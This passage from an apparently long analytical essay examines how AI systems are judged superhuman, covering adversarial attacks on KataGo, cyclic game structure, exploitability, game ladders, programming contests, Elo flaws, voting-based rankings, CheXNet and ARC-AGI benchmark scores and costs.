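KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47 percent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks and tried two defences of their own. First, over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Second, they changed the type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues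 instead trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This program won two of three games against professionals.

| Defended program | Its visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
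| KataGo, December 2023, same method | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same method | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same method | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The first row gives 10 percent instead of 14 because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The last figure is so large because the transformer had little training and the adversary built on the original one.)

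All the attacks in the table use some form of ring. Another adversary exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 network. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board stopped KataGo from recapturing. The adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

The defences made attacks require more compute and succeed less reliably. After the nine rounds, for example, a new adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Each defence worked well against the attack it was trained on, but none stopped a newly trained adversary.

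In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, KataGo's developer, Wu, explained why such patches don't generalise. Ring positions rarely arise when KataGo plays itself, so it has few examples to learn from. They also vary enormously in the size of the ring, the safety of the group inside and the number of free points around each group. An adversary finds one or two of the many kinds that KataGo misjudges, and nothing pushes it to find the rest. Wu had described another obstacle earlier, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. KataGo first learned to judge positions just before the capture, and it took several generations of networks to learn to judge the earlier moves that made the capture inevitable.

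The published attacks appear to target no KataGo network newer than May 2024. KataGo switched to transformers in the summer of 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports significantly stronger analysis, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that the switch alone is unlikely to fix the weakness, although they leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer might.

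### Games as spinning tops

Cycles are common in games, and in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer a theory of where they occur. They picture all the ways of playing a game as a spinning top standing on its point. Height represents overall strength, and width represents how many strategies at that strength beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at middling strength, where one opening or style counters another. It narrows towards the best play because fewer styles remain good enough, and towards the worst because few strategies lose to everything. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that people enjoy games with this shape because players improve with practice and still have room for different styles.

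They also prove that many games contain extremely long cycles. The theorem depends on how much information the players can pass to each other through their moves while either side can still win or lose. If each can send $n$ bits, then for any table of results between $2^n$ players, there are $2^n$ strategies that produce exactly those results when played against each other.

The proof constructs them by giving each player a number, which the player spells out with its opening moves. Both players then look up their pairing in the table, and the designated loser loses on purpose. In Go, each player can fill 180 points on its own half of the board in any order, enough to send about 1,000 bits. Either player can still resign afterwards, so both results remain possible. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for any table of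 47 players.

The theorem reveals little about skilled play, because its strategies involve losing on purpose. Czarnecki and colleagues describe these strategies as weak, doubt that people would ever play them, and say that the theorem does not prove the spinning-top shape. Their evidence for the shape comes from experiments in which, for most of the games, they created about 1,000 players by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds. Some of these players were programmed to try to lose.

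They then sorted the players into clusters. The first cluster contained the players in a Nash equilibrium, a mixture that no single player can beat on average. They removed these players and repeated the process to find each later cluster. A large cluster contains many players who counter one another. In the games that people play for fun, the clusters were largest at intermediate strength, as the theory predicts, but the Go board was only 3×3.

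In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human play. They collected over a billion games from the chess sites Lichess and FICS, but analysed only a sample of 120,000 games per month from Lichess. They grouped players by rating, worked out which groups outscored which, and counted cycles of three groups. The cycles were most common at ratings of 1300 to 1700 and rarer above and below that range. In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found a similar shape in over 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

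The chess result is weaker evidence than one might expect from a billion games. Its cycles are between rating groups, so they don't show that one person's style counters another's. Where two groups had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the score that Elo predicts, and Elo's predictions never contain cycles. Most players are rated between 1300 and 1700, so some of the narrowing at either end may be due to missing games.

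### Whether KataGo's defeat refutes the picture

Wang and colleagues present their result as a challenge to this theory. If games become more transitive as skill rises, comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, but the ones they report clearly are not.

The result rules out the strictest version of the theory for Go, in which strategies lie in layers, each strategy beats everything in the layers below, and cycles occur only within a layer. KataGo, the professionals, the amateurs and the adversary would all have to share one layer, stretching from novices to far above the best human. Czarnecki and colleagues did not expect real games to fit such strict layers, which is why they used clusters.

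Clustering also ranks these players oddly. Suppose that the four players in the loop always win or lose as shown and that professionals also beat the adversary. KataGo, the professional and the adversary then form a rock-paper-scissors trio, so the equilibrium mixes them equally and they make up the first cluster. The amateur loses to KataGo and the professional and is placed in the second cluster, below the adversary, even though the amateur beats the adversary every time.

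The theory holds up better, however, when players are judged by average strength. The adversary beats KataGo and, occasionally, similar programs, but loses to almost everyone else. Its cycle connects players of very different strength, whereas the theory is mainly about cycles among players at about the same level. Most of the experiments behind the theory were very unlikely to find such a cycle, because they sampled standard search programs, none of them trained to beat a particular opponent. The exception was the computer game StarCraft II, whose players came from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar, which included "exploiters" trained to beat other agents.

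The very tip of the spinning top also has no cycles, because a perfect player never loses a match in which the players swap colours. KataGo is evidently some way below perfection, however far it is above people. The spinning top is still a reasonable picture of ordinary players, but it doesn't mean that a very strong player will always beat a weak one that has prepared for it.

### Average results and worst results

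Whether KataGo is superhuman depends on which opponents count. It does better than any person against ordinary opponents, but worse than an amateur would against an opponent prepared specifically for it. The post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* based its conclusion on its losses to prepared opponents. A commenter called the title misleading because people were using a strategy that a KataGo-style program had found with a lot of computing power.

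The standard measure of the worst case is exploitability. If $u(\sigma, \pi)$ is the average score of strategy $\sigma$ against player $\pi$, and $v$ is the value of the game, meaning the score under perfect play, then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v.$$

When players swap colours and a win counts as 1, $v$ is 0.5. A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, and a player that some opponent always beats has 0.5. Nobody can check every possible strategy in Go, so a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

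Average results and exploitability can rank players in opposite orders. In a rock-paper-scissors club where everyone else plays scissors, a member who always plays rock wins every game, while one who chooses at random scores 50 percent. But the member who always plays rock has the highest possible exploitability, and the random player has none.

Tseng and colleagues' results include a real case in which the program that wins head to head does worse against its best known adversary. The original 2022 KataGo beat the version hardened by nine rounds of defence in 66 percent of games at 4,096 visits each, a lead of about 115 Elo points. At the same setting, the best known adversary for each version won 97 percent of games against the original and 59 percent against the hardened version. Exploitability is therefore at least 0.47 for the original and at least 0.09 for the hardened version. A better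 attack on the hardened version might close the gap, though its adversary already had more than three times as much training.

Such lower bounds tell us little if the attack is weak. Li and colleagues trained opponents against their xiangqi program JiangJun and against an AlphaZero-style program. The opponents won 8.41 percent of their games against JiangJun and 25.53 percent against the other program, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that JiangJun is closer to perfect play. But a copy of either program would be expected to score 50 percent against the original, so the trained opponents probably had not found much of a weakness in either.

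Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that compares systems directly with people. They call a system "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently do much better by taking over some of its decisions. An all-knowing observer picks when the person takes over, but the person has no hindsight. All the Go programs they tested fail this standard, because almost any amateur who took over when the ring was in danger would capture the group inside and save the game.

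One reply is that people are exploitable too, but hardly anyone attacks them this way. The adversary played about a million games against KataGo, which could not learn from its losses during those games. No professional has faced an opponent with that much practice against a fixed copy of them. The closest example in chess is Leela, which its developers tuned to exploit human mistakes and which beats grandmasters after giving up a rook. But Leela is a very strong player in its own right, while the program that beats KataGo plays like a novice. Nobody has shown that a novice-level program can do the same to a professional.

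The reply is right that the experiments do not show KataGo to be more exploitable than a professional. Showing that would require a comparable attack on both. A person would also notice the trick after a few losses and change their play, whereas KataGo changes only when its developers retrain it. Being able to adapt is an advantage for people, but it makes their exploitability hard to define, because the formula assumes a fixed way of playing.

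The experiments show that KataGo lacks dominance over people, if each opponent counts as a separate task. Whether it is better overall then depends on how often it meets each kind of opponent. Suppose KataGo scores 99 percent against ordinary opponents and 3 percent against the adversary, while a professional scores 80 and 100 percent. KataGo has the better average as long as it meets the adversary in fewer than about one game in six. Players who use KataGo to analyse their games easily meet that condition, and in Arbital's terms it can be strongly superhuman without being efficient. In a match for money against someone who has studied the ring attack, the professional would be the safer choice.

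## Online ladders: StarCraft II, Codeforces and chatbot votes

To compare chess and Go programs with people, analysts have to link rating pools whose players have played few or no games against each other. A program that plays strangers on a public gaming site gets a rating on the same scale as its human opponents, so it doesn't need that link.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map that neither can see in full. Each player picks one of three "races" with different units. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports final ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races. On average,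 these ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8 percent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

The other 0.2 percent is about 180 people. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player and co-author of the paper, was rated above AlphaStar, averaging 6,336 over 200 recent matches. Battle.net's ratings work much like Elo but use a normal curve, so a player who leads by $d$ points wins with probability about $\Phi(d/568)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. By that formula, Wünsch would beat AlphaStar's strongest version 54 percent of the time and its weakest 81 percent. These predictions are more trustworthy than the ones for Stockfish and the chess champion, because AlphaStar's win rates against people closely followed the formula.

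In April 2019 OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for Dota 2, beat the game's reigning world champions, a team called OG, by two games to none. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities. OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days to find out whether unusual play could exploit it consistently. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games and that only 29 of 3,193 teams beat it. The total includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, which OpenAI counted as wins. Without those, the figure is 99.0 percent.

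Both companies restricted the play, in different ways.

| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the game | All three races, on four of the seven maps in use | 17 of 117 heroes, and no items that let one player control several units |
| View | Full detail only where it points its camera | All visible information at once |
| Speed | At most 22 actions in five seconds; about 110 milliseconds to act, and 370 on average between looks | 217 milliseconds on average to react |
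| Scripts written by people | None | Buying items and running the team's courier |
| Opponents | Strangers who did not know they faced AlphaStar | The world champions, then anyone who signed up |

AlphaStar's camera and action limits affected its results. In December 2018 an earlier version, with no camera and a looser limit on actions, won all ten games against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, although Wünsch was not playing his usual race. A prototype that had to use a camera then lost to Komincz. One game is weak evidence, but in a separate test the camera cut a simpler version's win rate against the game's built-in bot from 96 to 87 percent.

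Even with the limits, AlphaStar and human players did not compete under the same conditions. AlphaStar averaged 200 to 259 actions a minute, depending on race, while human players averaged 234 to 317. But Vinyals and colleagues concede that these rates are hard to compare, since a computer can carry out every action precisely. AlphaStar could also select any group of its units anywhere on the map, and its interface listed facts that people have to remember, such as upgrades to an opponent's armour. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) quotes Wünsch, who found the play very fair and said that it "doesn't feel superhuman".

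### Which restrictions a superhuman claim must drop

A claim that a program has surpassed human players must either be based on the full game or include any restriction that removes part of it. OpenAI Five was better than the world champions at Dota 2 with 17 heroes. Those heroes make 6,188 possible teams of five, compared with about 168 million from the full 117, and much of a professional's knowledge presumably concerns the rest. Berner and colleagues argue that they restricted the pool mostly to avoid extra training. Early learning was only about 20 percent slower when they trained with 80 heroes, so they expect that the larger pool would have required about a fifth more training. They add that the slowdown might grow later in training.

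A StarCraft program must be limited to human speed to support a claim about its judgement, but not a claim that it wins. People likewise call chess engines superhuman without slowing their calculation to a human pace. StarCraft's designers built the game around how fast people can act, and earlier bots that carried out tens of thousands of actions a minute made some strategies useless. Such a bot could win through superhuman speed despite mediocre planning. Vinyals and colleagues say that no notion of fairness in real-time matches between people and computers is universally accepted, which seems right, because the fair conditions depend on which claim is being tested.

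AlphaStar also played anonymously, so its opponents could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues say they did not measure how easily people could exploit it in repeated play, and they halted an earlier round of testing because players had recognised the program. OpenAI Five faced a harder test, since teams could return and try again, but four days of human experiments are a much weaker test than the million training games used to train the attack on KataGo.

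By these standards, neither result from 2019 supports the full claim. AlphaStar played nearly the whole game but ranked below the best people. OpenAI Five did beat the best people, though only at a reduced game, and it is hard to tell from two wins against OG how large its lead was. A second program that OpenAI trained from scratch soon won over 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five, equivalent to a lead of more than 675 Elo points, so much stronger play was possible than the level that had beaten the champions.

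### Codeforces and the top of the table

Codeforces is a website that runs timed programming contests and rates the entrants. A contest has many entrants instead of two, but Elo can treat it as a set of games in which each contestant beats everyone who finishes lower. To rate a model, researchers insert its result into the standings and look for the rating at which Elo would expect that result. If the model comes in place $m$ against people with ratings $r_j$, its rating $r$ solves

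$$1 + \sum_j \frac{1}{1+10^{(r-r_j)/400}} = m.$$

Each term in the sum is one person's chance of finishing ahead of the model. Suppose 1,000 people, all rated 2000, enter a contest. Eleventh place gives the model a rating of about 2800, third place 3080 and second place 3200. First place would require the sum to be zero, and no finite rating makes it zero.

High ratings also depend on the size of the field. If 10,000 people rated 2000 took part instead of 1,000, second place would give a rating of 3600, although the extra people are no stronger. The formula treats a few hours of work by the model as thousands of separate games, but a single lucky idea could win nearly all of them at once. Averaging over many contests reduces the effect of luck but not the effect of field size.

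GPT-4o earned a Codeforces rating of 808 in simulated contests in 2024, ahead of 11 percent of human competitors, and a newer model reached 1807, according to an OpenAI text that sberens posted on the site. *Solvita* (2026) rated a system that runs a language model in a loop of cooperating agents. Over 12 past contests, all three versions reached 3000 or more, while the same models without the loop stayed between 2700 and 2850. The best people are still rated well above the system. By May 2026, the competitors known as jiangly and tourist had both reached 4000, according to *Two Legends.One Milestone.4000 rating* (theoinfo, 2026).

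According to AI Beat (2026), the system described in *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) came first in three consecutive live Codeforces rounds in March 2026, ahead of every human entrant. The best earlier result was an eighth place for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The company calculated that result itself after giving the model one attempt at each of 222 past problems, rather than entering it in live contests (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, 2026).

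Three first places establish an order, but they provide almost no evidence of the size of the gap. A contestant equal to the strongest person present would finish ahead of that person three times in a row one time in eight. If a system keeps winning, its results put no upper limit on its rating unless other machines enter and fill the gap, as engines do in chess.

A contest can run out of hard enough problems as well as strong enough opponents. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, a contest for 12 of the world's best programmers, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points. The best person scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), and nobody else solved two of the five. On problems from earlier contests, the system had typically solved everything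 in under an hour. Once a system reaches the maximum score, the contest can distinguish it from a better system only by time.

OpenAI's system also won the finals' heuristic division, in which programmers compete to improve their score on an open-ended task. Przemysław "Psyho" Dębiak, who had beaten OpenAI's model there a year earlier, guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the winning score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). Even so, extra working time gives a finite measure of the lead, much as playing without a rook does in chess.

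Programming contests again raise the question of equal conditions, mainly over the number of attempts allowed. According to the text that sberens posted, an OpenAI model scored roughly 215 points on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils, under the contest's submission limit. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system working under the pupils' own limits on time, internet access and submissions scored 535.4 out of 600 at IOI 2026, compared with 498.27 for the best pupil. Together with the AtCoder result, this is strong evidence that the best systems now rank above the best people at programming contests, although no rating yet shows by how much.

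### Arena: ratings without people in the pool

Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, on which a model that leads another by 200 points wins about three votes in four. These ratings measure only voters' preferences between chatbots. Even a very high rating does not place a model above people, because no person writes any of the answers being compared and the overall level of an Elo scale is arbitrary.

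The votes reflect more than taste. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?* found a correlation of 0.89 between ten models' Arena ratings and their scores on MMLU, a test of general and specialist knowledge. Experts score about 90 percent on MMLU in their own fields, so one could try to estimate their Arena rating by fitting a line through the models' results. That rating would describe how voters respond to experts' answers, even though no one had voted on any.

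Arena could compare models with human experts by having experts write some of the answers and hiding who wrote which. Even then, a high rating would show only that voters prefer a model's answers to an expert's. That preference may be most of what matters for a poem, but voters who cannot check the answers to a medical question may choose the clearer one over the correct one.

### Two faults that need no cycle

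No single ranking can represent a cycle like the one in Go, but Elo can also misrank players when there is no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) give a family of three-player examples in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Suppose that Ann beats both Ben and Cara 55 percent of the time, and that Ben beats Cara 95 percent of the time. Ann should rank first, Ben second and Cara third. But if all three play each other equally often, Elo rates Ben above Ann, because his wins against Cara bring his overall score to 70 percent, while Ann's is 55.

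Elo ranks players in such a schedule by their total scores, so Ben ranks first. The best-fitting ratings put him 77 points ahead of Ann, which implies an expected score of 39 percent for her against him. The fault doesn't require extreme numbers. If Ann beats each opponent 55 percent of the time, Ben overtakes her once he beats Cara more than 65 percent of the time. A machine that narrowly beat every person, weak or strong, could also be rated below a champion who beat the weaker players by a wide margin.

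Near-copies of a player cause the second fault. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) considers three agents in which A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.52 and A beats C with probability 0.90. No set of Elo ratings fits all three probabilities, because Elo assumes that odds multiply, and the first two would then imply that A beats C with probability only 0.57. With one of each agent and equal numbers of games, the best fit puts A 221 points above C and predicts that A will score 0.78 against C.

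If the pool contains ten copies of B, A and C are unchanged and so are their results against each opponent, but most of their games are now against a copy of B. The ratings shift to fit those games more closely and the games between A and C less closely. Lanctot and colleagues report that A's lead over C falls to 98 points and its predicted score against C to 0.631, although the true score is still 0.90. (Solving the equations for a pool in which every pair plays equally often gives slightly lower numbers, 88 points and 0.62.) As more copies are added, the lead would shrink towards 49 points.

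Copies can change the order too. Ben leads Ann in the earlier example because half of his games are against Cara. If eight identical Bens enter the pool, each plays mostly other Bens and scores 50 percent against them, so Ann moves into first place. Here the copies correct the ranking, but they could just as easily make a correct one wrong. Developers who enter many versions of one program can therefore change their rivals' ratings without intending to.

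### Repairs and what they cost

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and setting the logarithm of the odds that player $i$ beats player $j$ to $u_i v_j - v_i u_j$. If every $v$ is 1, this is ordinary Elo. If the $v$s are positive but differ, it can be rewritten as

$$v_i v_j\left(\frac{u_i}{v_i} - \frac{u_j}{v_j}\right).$$

The ratio $u/v$ then gives the ranking, and $v$ describes how decisive a player's games usually are. Ratios of 2, 1.2 and 0 for Ann, Ben and Cara, with $v$ at 0.1, 2.5 and 1, reproduce their results almost exactly and rank them in the right order. Ann wins a little more than half the time against anyone, and in Ben's games the higher-ranked player is usually a strong favorite.

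Bertrand and colleagues found that this method predicted real results better than Elo did. However, the ratio $u/v$ is only an ordinal scale. Many other sets of numbers fit Ann, Ben and Cara just as well, with the same order but different spacing, so the gaps between players have no meaning. The method also has twice as many numbers to estimate as Elo, which is a drawback when most pairs have rarely met. Where cycles account for the largest part of the results, it yields no ranking.

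Nash averaging, an earlier proposal, solves the problem of copies. It finds the equilibrium mixture of players, the one that no player can beat on average, and ranks everyone by their results against that mixture. Ten copies of a player share the weight that one would have had. But the ranking can leave out most of the evidence. In the example, the mixture consists of Ann alone. Ben and Cara both score 45 percent against her, so they rank equal even though Ben beats Cara 95 percent of the time. Lanctot and colleagues raise a similar objection for tests with many tasks, where a few tasks can determine the whole ranking.

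Some researchers recommend ranking agents with methods borrowed from elections. Each task or game is treated as a voter that ranks the agents, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The tasks don't need a common scale, so a time in a cycling race can count alongside a score in basketball. Evaluators can also give some tasks more votes, whereas Nash averaging sets the weights automatically.

A Condorcet winner is an agent that beats each of the others in a majority of votes, and it seems natural for a voting rule to rank such an agent first. It also seems natural that if a rule picks the same winner on two separate sets of tasks, it should pick that winner on the combined set. Mathematicians have proved that no rule without an element of chance can guarantee both.

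| Voting method | Always picks a Condorcet winner | Resists copies | Combined sets keep an agreed winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (points for each place) | No | No | Yes |
| Kemeny–Young | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs; Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maximal lotteries, which Lanctot and colleagues favour, meet all three conditions by allowing the winner to be chosen at random. The method gives each agent a probability of winning, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it by majority vote on average. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1, and agents in a cycle share it. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat the procedure on the rest. For Ann, Ben and Cara, with each game counted as a vote, the procedure gives the right order.

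A drawback of ranking by votes is that it doesn't show how much better one player is than another. Ann would finish first whether she beat Ben in 51 percent of games or in all of them. If a person and a machine took part, the method could rank the machine higher without showing whether the person had any chance of winning.

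## X-ray reading and visual puzzles: tests scored against people

Researchers rank a machine at reading X-rays by giving it and some people the same cases and comparing their scores, because X-ray reading produces no wins that could be turned into ratings. The ranking then depends on which people took the test and who supplied the right answers.

### CheXNet and four radiologists

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. The researchers trained it on nearly 99,000 images, with labels that software had extracted from radiology reports. Four radiologists at Stanford University, with 4 to 28 years of experience, labelled 420 other images. On these, CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, so the program beat three of the four. Its lead over their average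 was barely statistically significant.

The scores are F1 scores, calculated as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of flagged images that show pneumonia and recall $R$ is the share of pneumonia images that the reader flags. Calculating them requires knowing which patients had pneumonia, and the study had no independent test for that. Instead, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each of the five readers, including CheXNet, against the labels of each of the other four and averaged the results.

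F1 is the same whichever of two readers supplies the "truth", so each score is an average level of agreement. The published figures imply that CheXNet agreed with the radiologists more (0.435 on average) than they agreed with one another (about 0.37). (The radiologists' scores cover 16 comparisons, which sum to 6.18. Four of them are with CheXNet and sum to 1.74. The other twelve count each pair of radiologists twice and average 0.37.) CheXNet's higher agreement is a real achievement, but a reader who correctly saw pneumonia that the others missed would have lost points for it.

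Whether CheXNet counts as superhuman depends on which people it is compared with. Most adults have never learned to read an X-ray, so the program easily outranks the average adult, as would any junior doctor. It also outranks the average of the four radiologists in the study. But the study does not show that CheXNet is better than every person, which is what "superhuman" means in chess, because the best of only four radiologists scored slightly higher.

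The test also compared CheXNet only with radiologists who lacked information they normally use. They saw only a frontal view and knew nothing about the patient. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that up to 15 percent of accurate diagnoses need a side view, and that radiologists do worse without a patient's history. CheXNet had neither the side view nor the history, so the conditions were equal.

### o3 and the coloured grids

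The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, which need no specialist training. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5 percent of 100 puzzles that the organisers had kept off the internet, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). GPT-4o had scored 5 percent earlier that year.

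People often compare o3's score with an average of 64 percent for paid online workers. That figure comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested over 900 workers on puzzles from a different set, the 400 public evaluation puzzles. The workers had three attempts at each puzzle, while the official rules allow two. On the same 400 puzzles, o3 scored 91.5 percent, and the workers averaged 60.2 percent after two attempts. Matching the puzzles and attempts widens the gap from 23 points to 31. About a quarter of the workers dropped out early, but even if they had solved everything they skipped, the average would have been only about 65 percent.

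The average worker is only one possible reference group, and other groups did better than o3. The LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated* quotes ARC Prize's results for two people who took an entire private test set.

| Who | Puzzles | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Average online worker, two attempts | 400 public | 60.2% |
| o3, sampled 1,024 times per puzzle | 400 public | 91.5% |
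| At least one of about ten workers, two attempts each | 400 public | 97.8% |
| o3, sampled 1,024 times per puzzle | 100 semi-private | 87.5% |
| Two individual testers | 100 private | 97% and 98% |

The workers also varied widely around this average. Each received five randomly chosen puzzles. If all the workers had been equally able, about one in nine would have solved all five. In fact, 34 percent solved every puzzle they tried, though some of them quit before the fifth, and 17 percent solved none. So o3 was better at these puzzles than the average worker, but probably not better than a sizeable minority of workers.

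It was also true only of the preview. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC AGI* reports that it scored between 41 and 53 percent on the semi-private puzzles, which is probably below the average worker's score.

### ARC scores in late 2026

The best models now score far higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on the original puzzles, 95.8 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. The official human score is 100 percent on both later tests, but that is not a typical person's score on either.

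*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that ARC Prize tested 407 people in a conference room and kept a puzzle for the benchmark only if at least two of the nine or ten people who tried it solved it. The 100 percent human score therefore describes the panel as a whole. The LessWrong post estimates from ARC Prize's own chart that the average person solved 53 percent or less of the puzzles used to score models. It suggests that the puzzles may be hard, or that some may have several equally good answers, of which the designers accept only one. If such ambiguity were common, even an ideal solver would lose many points by chance, and the post predicted that no model would pass 95 percent. GPT-6.2's score suggests that difficulty is the main explanation.

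In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two people beat each game, but only 145 of 342 attempts (42 percent) on the 25 public games succeeded. Models earn points for using few actions compared with people. ARC Prize first compared them with the second-best player on each level, then switched to the median player because a single lucky run could distort the old standard. Only players who completed a level count towards its median. In one game, just two of 12 players reached the end, so the slower of the two sets the standard for the last level.

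According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a level is

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2, \text{ up to a maximum of } 1.15,$$

and the score for a game can't exceed 100 percent. Using about 7 percent fewer actions than the human standard is enough to reach the maximum for a level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2, used 52 percent fewer on average and beat the standard on 96 percent of levels. A model that saved only a tenth of the actions on every level would get the same 100 percent. The action counts give a size for the lead, but the headline score removes it.

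Astra's result depended heavily on how the test handled its memory. In the standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes a model writes, Astra's best score was 62.7 percent. When the set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9 percent. The standard set-up treats all models alike, but the second seems the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

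### The price of a correct answer

OpenAI had not published a price for o3 when it took the test. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that a smaller run over the 400 public puzzles cost $6,677 and that the full run used about 172 times as much computing. That makes roughly $2,900 a puzzle, which was widely repeated as $3,000. In 2025, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reported that the estimate had risen to as much as $30,000. ARC Prize has since lowered it to $4,560 for a semi-private puzzle and $1,900 for a public one. These estimates all describe the same test, in which o3 produced about 57 million tokens (word fragments) for each semi-private puzzle.

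LeGris and colleagues paid their workers $10 for five public puzzles, or $2 each, plus a $1 bonus if they had solved one randomly chosen puzzle and described the solution adequately. On these puzzles, o3 was much more accurate than a worker but cost nearly a thousand times as much. Neither is better on both measures, so choosing between them depends on how much a correct answer is worth. For $20, one could hire ten workers to try a puzzle, and on 97.8 percent of the puzzles at least one of them would succeed, although somebody would still have to pick out the right answer.

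A later result on ARC-AGI-2 is easier to interpret because the model was as good as people and cheaper, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and cost. According to the LessWrong post, GPT-5.2 solved 52.9 percent of the puzzles, about the same share as the average person, at $1.90 a puzzle, while ARC Prize had paid people $5 for each correct answer plus an attendance fee of at least $115.

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817. The semi-private set contains 55 games, according to *Schema* (2026), so that is about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses of $5 per game completed. Astra cost about 27 times as much per attempt, but people failed most of their attempts. At their success rate on the public games, each game they completed cost about $35, which lowers the ratio to ten. ARC Prize also prices the electricity a player's brain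 would use at 0.067 cents a game, and Astra cost about half a million times that. This last comparison is uneven because Astra's price includes chips, buildings and profit as well as electricity.

### Levels of rarity

Instead of choosing one reference group, researchers could compare a system with everybody. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose this for 18 dimensions of ability and knowledge, among them attention, logical reasoning and social understanding. A task's level on a dimension depends on how few people could do it. If a share $p$ of the world's population would succeed, the level is

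$$L = -\log_B p,$$

where the base $B$ is the factor by which each level is rarer than the one below. With a base of ten, one person in ten can do a level 1 task and one in a hundred a level 2 task. A system that handles level 3 tasks in one dimension and level 5 tasks in another has a profile that people can interpret without knowing any particular test. (Percentiles, which some definitions of general AI use, squeeze all the highest levels into the last fraction of a percent.)

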